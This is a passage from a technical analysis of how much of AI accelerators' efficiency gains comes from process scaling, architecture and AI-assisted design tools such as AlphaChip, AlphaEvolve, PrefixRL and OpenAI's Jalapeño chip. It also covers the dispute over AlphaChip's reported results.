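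Neural networks were the exception in their data. In a post for the blog Computer Architecture Today, the two researchers note that returns in deep learning were still improving, but they expected a plateau as the field matured. For FPGAs running neural networks, they projected that energy efficiency would improve by only a further 2.7 to 3.5 times by the 5 nm node, then the expected end of transistor scaling. This forecast is weak evidence about TPUs or datacentre GPUs because it is based on four years of results for two image classifiers.

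The paper's formulas also help explain why Dally's process factor is so small. They predict that a chip of the same area has about 20 times as many transistors at 5 nm as at 28 nm. But a chip limited to 300 watts can't run all of them at full speed, and the formulas for that power limit predict only about a threefold rise in the number of active transistors multiplied by clock speed. Dally's factor of 2.5 is close to that increase. Crediting the process with every additional transistor would attribute a much larger share of the same GPUs' gains to manufacturing.

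### Google's reply

In their 2026 paper on five generations of TPUs, Jouppi and colleagues claim that TPUs have "hurdled the Accelerator Wall". They describe the wall as the view that Moore's Law, the regular growth in transistors per chip, accounts for most of the benefit after the first couple of generations. As evidence against this view, they cite the 3,600-fold rise in the peak speed of a TPU supercomputer from v2 to Ironwood.

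Most of that number has little to do with design:

3,600 ≈ 36 (more chips) × 2 (8-bit format) × 50 (16-bit speed per chip).

The number of chips used does not measure the quality of each one, although connecting them in a network is an engineering achievement. The 50-fold gain per chip came with a 3.4-fold rise in rated power, so 16-bit efficiency rose 14.6-fold.

*Defying Moore* includes a scaling table in which power falls threefold from 16 nm to either 5 nm or 3 nm. If Ironwood uses one of these nodes, the process explains roughly a factor of 3 in the 14.6-fold gain in energy efficiency over eight years, and all other causes together explain the remaining factor of about 4.9. That is more than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so on this rough estimate Google's claim holds for energy efficiency, but with a factor of about 5 rather than 3,600.

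By the same method, causes other than process accounted for a 2.3-fold gain from TPU v2 to v4 and a 2.1-fold gain from v4 to Ironwood. Each period lasted four years, so there is no clear sign that these gains have slowed. Some of the later gain probably came from packaging and better power delivery, which *The Accelerator Wall* did not study separately.

The result looks worse for Google when measured by speed. TPU v4 has 2.2 times as many transistors as v3 and a clock 1.12 times as fast, so in the simplest version of Fuchs and Wentzlaff's calculation it should be about 2.5 times as fast. It was 2.1 times as fast, which gives a specialisation return of 0.85. About half of the extra transistors went into the 128 MiB memory, which increased speed by only a fifth but probably also saved energy by avoiding HBM accesses.

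Jouppi and colleagues also write that TPUs evolved mainly by gaining more and larger components, with few new kinds of circuit. This is the parallelism that Fuchs and Wentzlaff say depends on transistors.

New workloads can still make specialised circuits worthwhile. TPUs contain SparseCores, units for the large lookup tables of recommendation models. On TPU v4, these models run five to seven times as fast with SparseCores as with the tables kept in the host computer's memory. The SparseCores use only about 5% of the chip's area and power. Designers of Bitcoin mining chips had no such opportunity, because the computation never changed.

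### Packaging and HBM

The table shows how Google increased the memory bandwidth of its TPUs. The bandwidth per stack is the total bandwidth divided by the number of stacks.

| TPU | Memory type | HBM stacks | GB per second per stack | Total GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | HBM2 | 2 | 350 | 700 |
| v3 | HBM2 | 4 | 225 | 900 |
| v4 | HBM2 | 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
| v5p | HBM2E | 6 | 461 | 2,765 |
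| Ironwood | HBM3E | 8 | 913 | 7,300 |

Total bandwidth rose 10.4-fold because there were 4 times as many memory stacks and each was 2.6 times as fast. The number of stacks depends on packaging, since they have to sit right beside the processor. Ironwood has four along each side of its two compute dies. Memory makers supplied the faster stacks, so a search over Google's part of the chip could not have produced the gain in speed per stack, though it could have set the number of stacks.

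Peak speed per rated watt gives memory no credit, and more HBM even lowers the ratio by adding to the rated power. *Defying Moore* shows how much this omission can matter with a model that sorts a program's running time by what limits it:

speedup = 1 / (b/S_b + c/S_c + l/S_l).

Here b, c and l are the shares of time limited by memory bandwidth, arithmetic and latency, and each S is the speedup of that share. The article treats bandwidth as independent of the process, since chips made at 16 nm can also use HBM, and so sets S_b to 1.

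In its case for language models, the shares are 26%, 64% and 10%. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm makes the arithmetic up to 14.5 times as fast, but the whole program speeds up by at most 2.9 times. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic, the 26% of time spent waiting for memory would keep the total speedup below 4 times. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the gain is 1.45 times.

The model tends to overestimate gains somewhat. For the step from NVIDIA's V100 GPU to the A100, it predicts a gain of 2.3 times on BERT, against a measured 2.1, and 1.8 times on a recommendation model, against a measured 1.2. *Defying Moore* also describes a 12 nm design called Galileo that would outperform the 7 nm A100 and the 5 nm H100 through architecture alone. Galileo's results come from modelling and simulation, so they are no more certain than those of the searched designs.

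### Why the shares depend on the order

Speed often depends on two improvements together, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. For a program that does 200 operations per byte of memory traffic, the formula for achievable speed gives the following values for TPU v5p, Ironwood and two hypothetical mixtures of them.

| 16-bit arithmetic from | Memory from | Trillion operations per second | Gain |
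|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | v5p | 459 | – |
| Ironwood | v5p | 553 | 1.2× |
| v5p | Ironwood | 459 | 1.0× |
| Ironwood | Ironwood | 1,460 | 3.2× |

Faster arithmetic alone gives a gain of 1.2 times and faster memory alone gives none, but together they give 3.2 times. If arithmetic improves first, it accounts for 1.2 times and memory for the remaining factor of 2.6. If memory improves first, it accounts for none of the gain and arithmetic for all 3.2 times. The geometric mean of the two orders is about 2.0 for arithmetic and 1.6 for memory, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't describe what either improvement would do alone.

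The gain from one chip generation to the next also depends on how well engineers have tuned the software on each chip. Google searched for better ways to connect a group of 512 TPU v4 chips and divide a model among them. With the configurations it found, GPT-3 trained 1.2 times as fast as with an expert's configuration, and another language model trained 2.3 times as fast as with a novice's.

Comparing two designs on the same process keeps process differences out of the ratio between them, but the best design can still depend on the process. FAST-Large fills 70% of the permitted area on a process below 10 nm. If that process is similar to 7 nm, the scaling table in *Defying Moore* implies that the same circuits would take up almost three times as much area on TPU v3's 16 nm process, about twice the limit. A search for that process would have been limited to designs with a smaller memory or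 fewer multipliers, and FAST-Large loses most of its advantage on BERT without its large memory.

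## Company records of which searched designs reached shipped chips

FAST's designs exist only in simulation, but searched designs for smaller parts of a chip have gone into production. Google has used AI to place blocks on its TPUs and to rewrite an arithmetic circuit, and NVIDIA has reported using AI-designed arithmetic circuits in its Hopper GPUs. The companies have disclosed gains for single blocks, such as shorter wires or a smaller adder, but have not reported how much these parts improve a whole chip's performance per watt.

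### No documented chip with a searched architecture

Google's accounts of using AI to design its chips since the FAST paper are about layouts and circuits, and none describes a shipped chip whose overall architecture came from a search.

This is only weak evidence that no such chip exists, because companies keep much of their design work secret. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, state that Google's layout tool has contributed to other hardware that they cannot yet disclose. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a coding agent as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. That work could include choosing the sizes of arrays and memories.

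A resemblance between a searched design and a real chip doesn't prove that the chip used the design. TPU v4's large shared memory matches FAST-Large's, but TPU v4 came first.

### How AlphaChip places blocks

The best-documented case is AlphaChip, Google's floorplanning tool. It decides where to place a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks, many of them memory arrays. A chip also has far more small logic gates, called standard cells. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares macro placement to a game in which the program starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time and receives a score for the finished layout. AlphaChip learns which placements score well through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It first practises on blocks from earlier TPUs, a step called pre-training.

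Ideally, a layout would be scored on the power and speed of the finished circuit. Computing these requires routing every wire and checking the timing of every signal, which takes too long for each practice layout. *DiversePlace* (2026) explains that learning-based placement tools therefore usually optimise an estimate called half-perimeter wirelength. For each group of connected components, the tool adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle that encloses them.

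AlphaChip adds two penalties to its wirelength estimate, one for crowding too many components together and one for crowding too many wires together. With the weights that independent researchers used in their tests, the score to minimise is

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

### AlphaChip layouts in three TPUs

Goldie and her co-authors, two of whom have since founded the chip-design startup Ricursive Intelligence, list the AlphaChip layouts that Google sent to the factory: 10 in TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in TPU v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium in October 2022. Google also adopted 7 for Axion, a general-purpose datacentre processor. A graph from Google DeepMind shows that AlphaChip's layouts needed 3.2% less wire than Google engineers' layouts on TPU v5e, and 6.2% less on Trillium.

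These counts don't show how much of each chip's area or power the blocks account for. The average saving may also overstate the method's benefit, because it may cover only the layouts that Google adopted and leave out blocks on which the engineers did better.

The savings do not add up from one generation to the next, because each compares AlphaChip with a human layout of the same chip. If AlphaChip had saved 6.2% on both TPU v5e and Trillium, it would have contributed nothing to the improvement between them. The actual rise from 3.2% to 6.2% contributes

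1 − (1 − 0.062)/(1 − 0.032) = 3.1%

less wire. To keep adding to generational gains, a design tool has to keep getting better itself.

Google DeepMind also claims that AlphaChip produces a layout in hours, rather than the weeks or months human designers need. This could shorten a chip project, although floorplanning is only one stage.

### From wirelength to power

Shorter wires save power because the chip has to charge and discharge them. The power that a circuit uses for switching is roughly

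P = α × C × V² × f,

where α is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is its total electrical capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Wires supply only part of C, and the transistors supply the rest. A chip also loses power through leakage, and HBM draws power outside the processor die. Cutting wirelength by 6% therefore cuts total power by less than 6%, unless it also lets engineers use smaller transistors or a lower voltage.

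Tests on public chip designs show that the connection is weak. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues routed layouts from several sources and then calculated power and timing. The table compares a commercial placement tool from Cadence with human experts on a 12 nm process. Its last column compares total negative slack, the total amount by which signals arrive late.

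| Test design | Change in wirelength | Change in power | Total lateness, tool relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (one processor core) | −19% | +1.0% | 1.3× |
| BlackParrot (four cores) | −6.6% | −0.5% | 9.0× |
| MemPool (cluster of small cores) | −7.7% | −2.8% | 1.1× |

The tool's layouts used less wire but had worse timing on all three designs, and its Ariane layout also used more power. A layout can shorten the total wirelength while lengthening the few paths that limit the clock speed. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) names other factors that wirelength doesn't measure, including power delivery and whether there is room to route the wires.

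The test designs BlackParrot and MemPool have wire savings close to AlphaChip's 6.2%, and their power fell by 0.5% and 2.8%, respectively. If TPU blocks respond similarly, AlphaChip's layouts lowered the power of the 25 Trillium blocks by perhaps 0.5 to 3%, and the whole chip's power by less. Layout would therefore account for very little of Trillium's claimed 67% gain in energy efficiency over TPU v5e. This estimate is rough because the test designs are processors on an older manufacturing process. Wires have improved less than transistors, so they may account for more of the power in a recent TPU.

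TPU v5p contains 15 AlphaChip layouts, but its peak speed per rated watt is only 6% higher than TPU v4's. Larger memories may have hidden some of the benefit by adding to the rated power, but such a small total gain makes a large contribution from layout unlikely.

### The dispute over AlphaChip's comparisons

AlphaChip's developers described it in a preprint in 2020 and in *Nature* in 2021. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat human ones in power, performance and area. They also reported better results than earlier software, including simulated annealing, an older search method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early in the search, simulated annealing also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck.

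A group inside Google, including the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, reported that well-implemented annealing did better than AlphaChip. A Google committee declined to publish the paper, saying its experiments did not support its conclusions. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reached a similar result in a separate 2023 study. Markov combined the evidence in a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*, alleging selective reporting and probable contamination of AlphaChip's test data.

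Goldie and colleagues reject these allegations and note that Markov offers no evidence of contamination. They also report that *Nature* investigated the concerns and published an addendum in September 2024 instead of a correction. Their technical reply is mainly about the 2023 study, which they say skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped some training runs too early and tested designs on outdated processes. On the Ariane processor, AlphaChip without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the quality that the pre-trained version reached in 6.

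Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiments with changes that address most of these objections.

| | AlphaChip in *Nature* | 2023 study | Updated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's public pre-trained model |
| Processes that generate practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Manufacturing processes | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

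They also doubled training from 200 to 400 rounds. The updated study still used fewer GPUs and practice processes than Google had, but the researchers cite Google's own later work to argue that using fewer makes training slower, not worse. One result supports their argument. On a version of Ariane that Google had published, their pre-trained AlphaChip reached a cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's reference run.

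Annealing reached 0.750 on the same design, a lead of less than 2%, but its layout needed 14% less wire. Over nine other combinations of design and process, annealing had the best cost in six and AlphaChip, with or without pre-training, in three. Annealing also used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine, but AlphaChip did better on total lateness in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases, taking less than 12 hours for each layout.

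AlphaChip also needed far more computation. For BlackParrot at 45 nm, Cheng and colleagues estimated that it used about 21,500 CPU-hours, counting each GPU as ten CPUs, while annealing used about 900 and the Cadence tool fewer than 3. Training was also unstable, so one run could produce a usable layout while another with identical settings on the same machine produced none.

Another disagreement is over how well the score predicts the final measurements. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane at 7 nm by score and by final measurements. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total lateness. Goldie and colleagues had already objected to a similar analysis in the 2023 study because it included only layouts with good scores. Leaving out bad layouts does tend to weaken a correlation, but a designer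 choosing among good layouts needs a score that ranks them accurately, and this score hardly does so for timing.

On public designs, the updated study is the stronger evidence, and it suggests AlphaChip is no better than well-tuned conventional methods. Results on TPU blocks could differ, since AlphaChip was trained on them and Google's internal version may be better than the public one. In May 2020 Google had engineers rank layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, ahead of human experts. It beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. They say the vendors' licences prevent them from publishing a direct comparison, so outsiders can't check the result.

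Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped develop AlphaChip. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Kahng is the senior author of an earlier placement program that AlphaChip was claimed to surpass.

Google's use of the layouts is still evidence of their quality. Goldie and her co-authors recall that winning the TPU team's trust took a long time. That team had little reason to put inferior layouts in an expensive chip. But production use shows only that a layout was good enough to choose, and a conventional tool might have found one just as good. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by an outside group, although Goldie and colleagues cite one by another team at Google.

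Researchers are still working on AlphaChip's weaknesses. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* criticises AlphaChip's inefficient use of training examples and favours learning the score from human experts' layouts, which would make the score less dependent on wirelength.

### AlphaEvolve's circuits for TPUs

AlphaEvolve searches over code instead of layouts. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions are then changed further. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced that the system had removed unnecessary bits from the RTL of a TPU arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google checked that the circuit still gave correct results, then integrated the change into an upcoming TPU.

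Synthesis tools, the conventional software that turns RTL into logic gates, independently found the same saving. They routinely remove logic that cannot affect a circuit's output, so the finished chip would probably have been no larger and used no more power without AlphaEvolve. The rewrite still showed that a language model could find a correct improvement in code that experts had already optimised, and do so earlier in the design process.

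In May 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit design, which Google had integrated into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs. Google DeepMind does not name the chip or say whether this circuit is related to the one from 2025. If the circuit is in TPU 8t or 8i, cloud customers could not yet use it in mid-November 2026.

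Google has not published area or power savings for either circuit, or a gain for a whole chip. Google Cloud says only that AlphaEvolve sped up the design of next-generation TPUs by finding more efficient arithmetic circuits.

Google does give figures for AlphaEvolve's software improvements, and one shows that speeding up a single routine can save little time overall. Google DeepMind says the system made an important matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. A routine that is 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for about 5% of training time before the speedup.

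### NVIDIA's learned adders

Adders are among the smallest parts that a search has designed. To add two numbers, a circuit has to pass carries from the lower digits to the higher ones. It can do this one digit at a time, which is slow but takes few gates, or work out groups of carries in parallel, which is faster but takes more gates. There are many possible arrangements between these extremes, up to about 2^465 for a 32-bit adder.

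*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) describes a search of this space at NVIDIA. A program starts with a simple adder and adds or removes one operation at a time. After each change, a synthesis tool calculates the circuit's area and delay, and the program receives a reward if they have fallen. The team trained separate versions that gave different priority to area and delay, to get adders ranging from small to fast.

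At equal delay, the best learned adders were up to 16.0% smaller than previously published designs for 32-bit adders and up to 30.2% smaller for 64-bit ones. In a further test on an 8 nm process, some were also smaller and faster than a commercial tool's adders. The team did not optimise power because simulating it took too much computation.

When Roy and colleagues had the program search with simple formulas instead of synthesis, it found adders that scored better than earlier ones by those formulas but became much worse after synthesis. This is direct evidence that a search can exploit errors in its model, even on a circuit far simpler than a whole accelerator. Synthesis made the search more reliable but slower. Each 64-bit circuit took up to 36 seconds on average, so the team ran 192 synthesis processes in parallel.

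NVIDIA has reported using circuits designed by reinforcement learning in Hopper, the generation of the H100. The savings in the paper are for test adders, and the average saving for the circuits in Hopper may differ. The saving for the whole chip is much smaller. If such adders took up 2% of a GPU and each became 30% smaller, the GPU would shrink by 0.6%. Filling that space with more arithmetic units would increase speed by a similar percentage. By comparison, 16-bit peak speed per rated watt rose by about 80% from the A100 to the H100.

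### Commercial design tools

Most chip companies buy their design software from a few vendors, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, so AI in these products could reach many more chips than Google's internal tools. Synopsys says its AI-driven optimiser, DSO.ai, lowers power and shortens time to market. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites announcements of newer products based on AI agents, including Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent, announced in February 2026, and a toolkit from Siemens. Both are for designing chips and checking that the designs behave correctly.

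These are vendors' claims, and their meaning depends on the design used for comparison. An optimiser that tries thousands of software settings will save more power on a design that engineers tuned for a week than on one they tuned for months. Vendors also tend to publicise their most successful projects. Outside tests have been rare because licences restricted them, but Cheng and colleagues report that vendors have relaxed some of their rules since 2022, which allowed Cheng's team to publish the scripts for its experiments.

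Their study also includes a rare independent test of a commercial product, Cadence's placement tool. Its layouts used the least wire on eight of nine combinations of design and process, and it finished BlackParrot at 45 nm in about 20 minutes. In Google's blind comparison, by contrast, AlphaChip beat two commercial tools by wide margins. If Cadence's tool was one of the two, newer software explains little of the difference, because its 2021 version needed only about 4% less wire than its 2019 version on a 7 nm Ariane test. The types of block, AlphaChip's training on TPUs or the way engineers ran the tools may explain more.

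MediaTek, a designer of chips for phones and other devices, has built its own tool on AlphaChip. Google DeepMind reports that MediaTek improved the power, performance and area of its most advanced chips, but gives no figures.

### Disclosed gains by chip

| Chip | Searched part | Evidence of use | Disclosed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None documented | Whole architecture, as in FAST | Simulation only | 3.7× Perf/TDP, simulated |
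| TPU v5e | Layout of 10 blocks | Google's list of tape-outs | 3.2% less wire than human layouts |
| TPU v5p | Layout of 15 blocks | Google's list of tape-outs | Between 3.2% and 6.2% less wire |
| Trillium | Layout of 25 blocks | Google's list of tape-outs | 6.2% less wire than human layouts |
| Axion | Layout of 7 blocks | Google's statement | No figure |
| Upcoming TPU (2025 announcement) | RTL of one arithmetic circuit | Google's statement | No figure; synthesis tools found the same saving |
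| Next-generation TPU (2026 announcement) | One circuit | Google's statement | No figure |
| Hopper GPUs | Arithmetic circuits | NVIDIA's statement | Up to 30.2% smaller in research tests of 64-bit adders |
| MediaTek's advanced chips | Layout, with an extended AlphaChip | Statements by Google and MediaTek | Better power, performance and area, no figure |

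## Measured silicon: OpenAI's Jalapeño and the part AI played in it

Jalapeño, an inference accelerator for language models, is the first chip OpenAI has designed for itself. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom and has published the savings that AI found in some of its circuits, along with measurements of the finished chip. At peak throughput, the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per rated watt as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems. The AI-assisted units are only about 10% smaller than the engineers' own versions, so most of that lead has other causes.

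### Results on InferenceX

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives results for three openly available language models on SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, with the same request lengths as in its Ironwood test. It compares Jalapeño with GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's own host processors. Jalapeño's number comes first in each pair below.

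| Model | Rival | Peak tokens per second per rated kilowatt | Gain | Time to complete answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.9× | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1.7× |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.7× | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 3.6× |
| Kimi K2.5 1T | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.5× | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 3.4× |

The two gains occur at different operating points, because peak throughput needs large batches and the answer times appear to be for one request at a time. On DeepSeek R1, for example, Jalapeño's shortest interval between tokens is 1.43 milliseconds, and at that speed about 1,000 output tokens account for most of the 1.65-second answer time. No user therefore gets both gains at once. Most of FAST's 55-fold gain over TPU v3 came from comparing a small batch with a large one, but Jalapeño's latency gain does not.

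OpenAI also lists throughput gains of 54, 104 and 56 times at the fastest token speed each rival can reach. At that speed, GB200 serves a single request (Shan, Xie and Nanos, *OpenAI Jalapeño*, SemiAnalysis, 2026). Its throughput is then less than 1% of its peak, so the large multiples mostly reflect how inefficient GPUs are at that extreme.

The comparison depends heavily on rated power, because OpenAI divides throughput by 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for GB200 and 1,400 for GB300. Multiplying by these ratings gives throughput per chip, which on GPT-OSS is 11% higher for Jalapeño than for GB200. On the two larger models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi, Jalapeño's throughput per chip is 17% and 23% lower than GB300's, so it leads there only in throughput per watt.

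The chip drew at most 550 watts in these tests. Using that figure instead of its rated power would raise its work per watt by at least 27%, but OpenAI gives no measured power for the GPUs, which probably also stayed below their ratings. Chip ratings leave out the rest of the system. Shan and colleagues put the power of a rack of 128 Jalapeños and its host computers at roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip.

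### Multi-token prediction

In OpenAI's headline comparison, both sides use single-token prediction, in which each pass through the large model produces one token per user. With multi-token prediction, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a version that yields up to eight tokens per pass.

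OpenAI showed a separate comparison on DeepSeek R1 in which only GB300 used multi-token prediction. Jalapeño's lead fell from 1.7 to about 1.5 times in work per watt and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in latency. ServeTheHome's live report implies at one point that NVIDIA's systems used multi-token prediction throughout, but OpenAI labels the headline results as single-token. OpenAI projects that the technique will cut Jalapeño's latency by a further three to five times at equal efficiency.

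### What SemiAnalysis checked, and the comparison with Rubin

OpenAI invited SemiAnalysis to its laboratory, where Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs and confirmed that answers to a set of school mathematics problems were about as accurate on Jalapeño as on NVIDIA's chips. However, OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full suite. SemiAnalysis also had no results from AgentX, its test of long, multi-turn conversations. These put more strain on the memory for past tokens and on the software that routes requests, so a chip that does well on single requests can do worse on AgentX.

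Shan and colleagues also call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". Jalapeño uses HBM4, as does NVIDIA's newer Rubin. In August 2026, Rubin systems were starting to reach customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

OpenAI's published results do not include Rubin, so SemiAnalysis compared Jalapeño with the Rubin results that NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave released in July. It found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin used multi-token prediction. The cost per token was about equal. The software for both chips was still immature, and NVIDIA had not yet let SemiAnalysis test Rubin and publish the results in the same way.

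NVIDIA claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times GB200's performance per megawatt. This doesn't show that Rubin beats Jalapeño, whose gains are below 2 times, because the two comparisons use different baselines. NVIDIA used GB200 results from 2025, when the chip's software was less developed, while OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the best results available in July 2026.

### What else separates the chips

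Jalapeño's specifications explain much of its lead over Blackwell. The table combines figures from Shan and colleagues with those in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Peak speeds are for dense 4-bit arithmetic, meaning they don't rely on a pattern of zeros in the data.

| | Jalapeño | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | N3P (3 nm) | 4NP (an older node) | N3P (3 nm) |
| Memory | HBM4 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
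| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 15.4 | 8 | 22 |
| Rated power (W) | 700 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 13,400 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Peak speed per rated watt | 19.1 | 10.7 | 15.2–19.4 |

Jalapeño's peak speed per rated watt is 1.8 times GB300's. According to Shan and colleagues, the 13,400 figure is for B0, a revision of the chip that is about 25% more efficient than the A0 version OpenAI tested. If all of that improvement were in peak speed, A0's advantage would be about 1.4 times. The measured gains of 1.5 and 1.7 times lie between these two values, so they are close to what we would expect from the specifications alone.

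Rubin uses the same process and memory type as Jalapeño, and its peak speed per rated watt is between 21% lower and 2% higher than Jalapeño's. Rubin leads under NVIDIA's higher inference rating of 50,000 trillion operations per second. Jalapeño therefore has no clear advantage in peak arithmetic per watt over a conventionally developed chip of the same period.

Higher memory bandwidth accounts for part of the latency gain. Each Jalapeño reads its memory 1.9 times as fast as a GB300. The remaining factor of about 1.8 could come from shorter delays inside the chip or from spreading a request over more chips. Shan and colleagues report that within eight days OpenAI's engineers went from splitting a model across 8 chips to splitting it across 32.

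Jalapeño also has a narrower purpose. It needs no hardware for training, and its 8-bit arithmetic peak is only 3,400 trillion operations per second, a quarter of its 4-bit peak. Most accelerators run 8-bit arithmetic at half their 4-bit speed, so a model that needs 8 bits throughout would lose much more speed on Jalapeño.

OpenAI credits its engineers, not an automated search, with the overall architecture. They divided the chip into 64 slices, each with fast access to its own part of the HBM, and added a separate network for exchanging partial results between cores. Shan and colleagues point out that the matrix arrays also handle small matrices well, as FAST's small arrays do.

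### The AI-assisted circuits

OpenAI's models worked mainly on arithmetic circuits. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, the company presented five savings over human-designed baselines. In November, OpenAI added details in the post *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*.

| Circuit | Improvement | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | 56% | Undisclosed mix of power, performance and area |
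| FP4 dot-product block | 21% | Undisclosed mix of power, performance and area |
| FP32 accumulator | 10% | Undisclosed mix of power, performance and area |
| Matrix unit | 10% | Area |
| SIMD (vector) unit | 8% | Area |
| Matrix unit, November figure | About 10% | Area of logic cells, team's estimate |
| Vector unit, November figure | About 13% | Area of logic cells, team's estimate |

The November post describes one multiplier that takes about 15% less cell area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. Its area multiplied by its latency is therefore about 57% lower (0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43). If this is the BF16 multiplier, the 56% may be a reduction in that product rather than a saving in area or power. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

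The two figures for the vector unit may also measure different things. A unit can contain memory blocks and space for wiring as well as logic cells, so the same change can save 13% of the cells and 8% of the whole unit. The team may also have counted more changes by November.

All of these savings depend on how good the human designs were. Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that human experts could have found the improvements too, but would have needed about a month. Part of the gain is therefore time saved, since engineers with a looser deadline might have reached the same circuits. OpenAI describes the changes as proven in silicon, which means the circuits work in the finished chip. Nobody built a second Jalapeño with the original circuits, so nobody has measured how the changes affected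 the whole chip.

AMD's next flagship GPU was a harder test because its engineers had already optimised the circuits heavily. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14%, again in an undefined mix of power, performance and area, and says this is about a year of normal progress, achieved in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent to the factory. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* cautions that the 14% applies to individual blocks and does not make the whole GPU 14% faster.

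OpenAI has also tried its models on whole processors, though only on two small open-source cores and in simulation. Each of the five got a better score for a new core, built only from a written specification, than for an improved version of the existing core. Part of the difference may come from leaving out features the test programs did not need, such as performance counters.

### From a smaller unit to a better chip

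OpenAI does not publish how much of Jalapeño's die the matrix units occupy. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor* could not even identify the type of matrix engine from a photograph. Suppose the share is 30%. The saving for the whole die is then

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03,

or 3%. With a share of 50%, it would be 5%. If the vector units occupy another 10% of the die, their 8% saving adds 0.8%.

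Engineers can make the die slightly smaller or fill the freed space with more matrix units. The original units now occupy 27% of the die instead of 30%, so the freed 3% has room for 11% more of them. Peak speed would rise by up to 11% if the chip had enough power and memory bandwidth to use the extra units, but memory-bound decoding would gain little. OpenAI chose to add circuits, and Tom's Hardware reports that the savings let engineers fit some into a block that would otherwise not have had room for them.

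The effect on efficiency is probably smaller. If the matrix units also draw 30% of the chip's power, and their power falls in proportion to their area, the chip uses 3% less power and does about 3% more work per watt. The measured lead over Blackwell is 50 to 90%.

AI may have contributed more through software. Jalapeño needs specially written routines (kernels) for each family of models, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote or tuned many of them. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-generated kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those of human experts. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) describes an attention routine that went from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. The final speed is high, but the 287-fold gain is a poor measure of how AI compares with experts because the starting version had hardly been tuned. The InferenceX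 results include the effect of these kernels, and OpenAI has not published the same tests with human-written kernels alone.

### Nine months from which starting point?

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Jalapeño had gone from "initial design" to tape-out in nine months, and said this was probably the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. Later accounts give a more precise starting point.

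| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team and designing |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| February 2025 | First RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | First chips return from the factory |
| August 2026 | Revised version (B0) in production at the factory |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Planned volume production |

The nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from mid-2024 to tape-out, and Infobae gives just under 20 months from the first architecture to the first chip. These different start and end points explain why Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, had heard figures of 9, 16 and 19 months.

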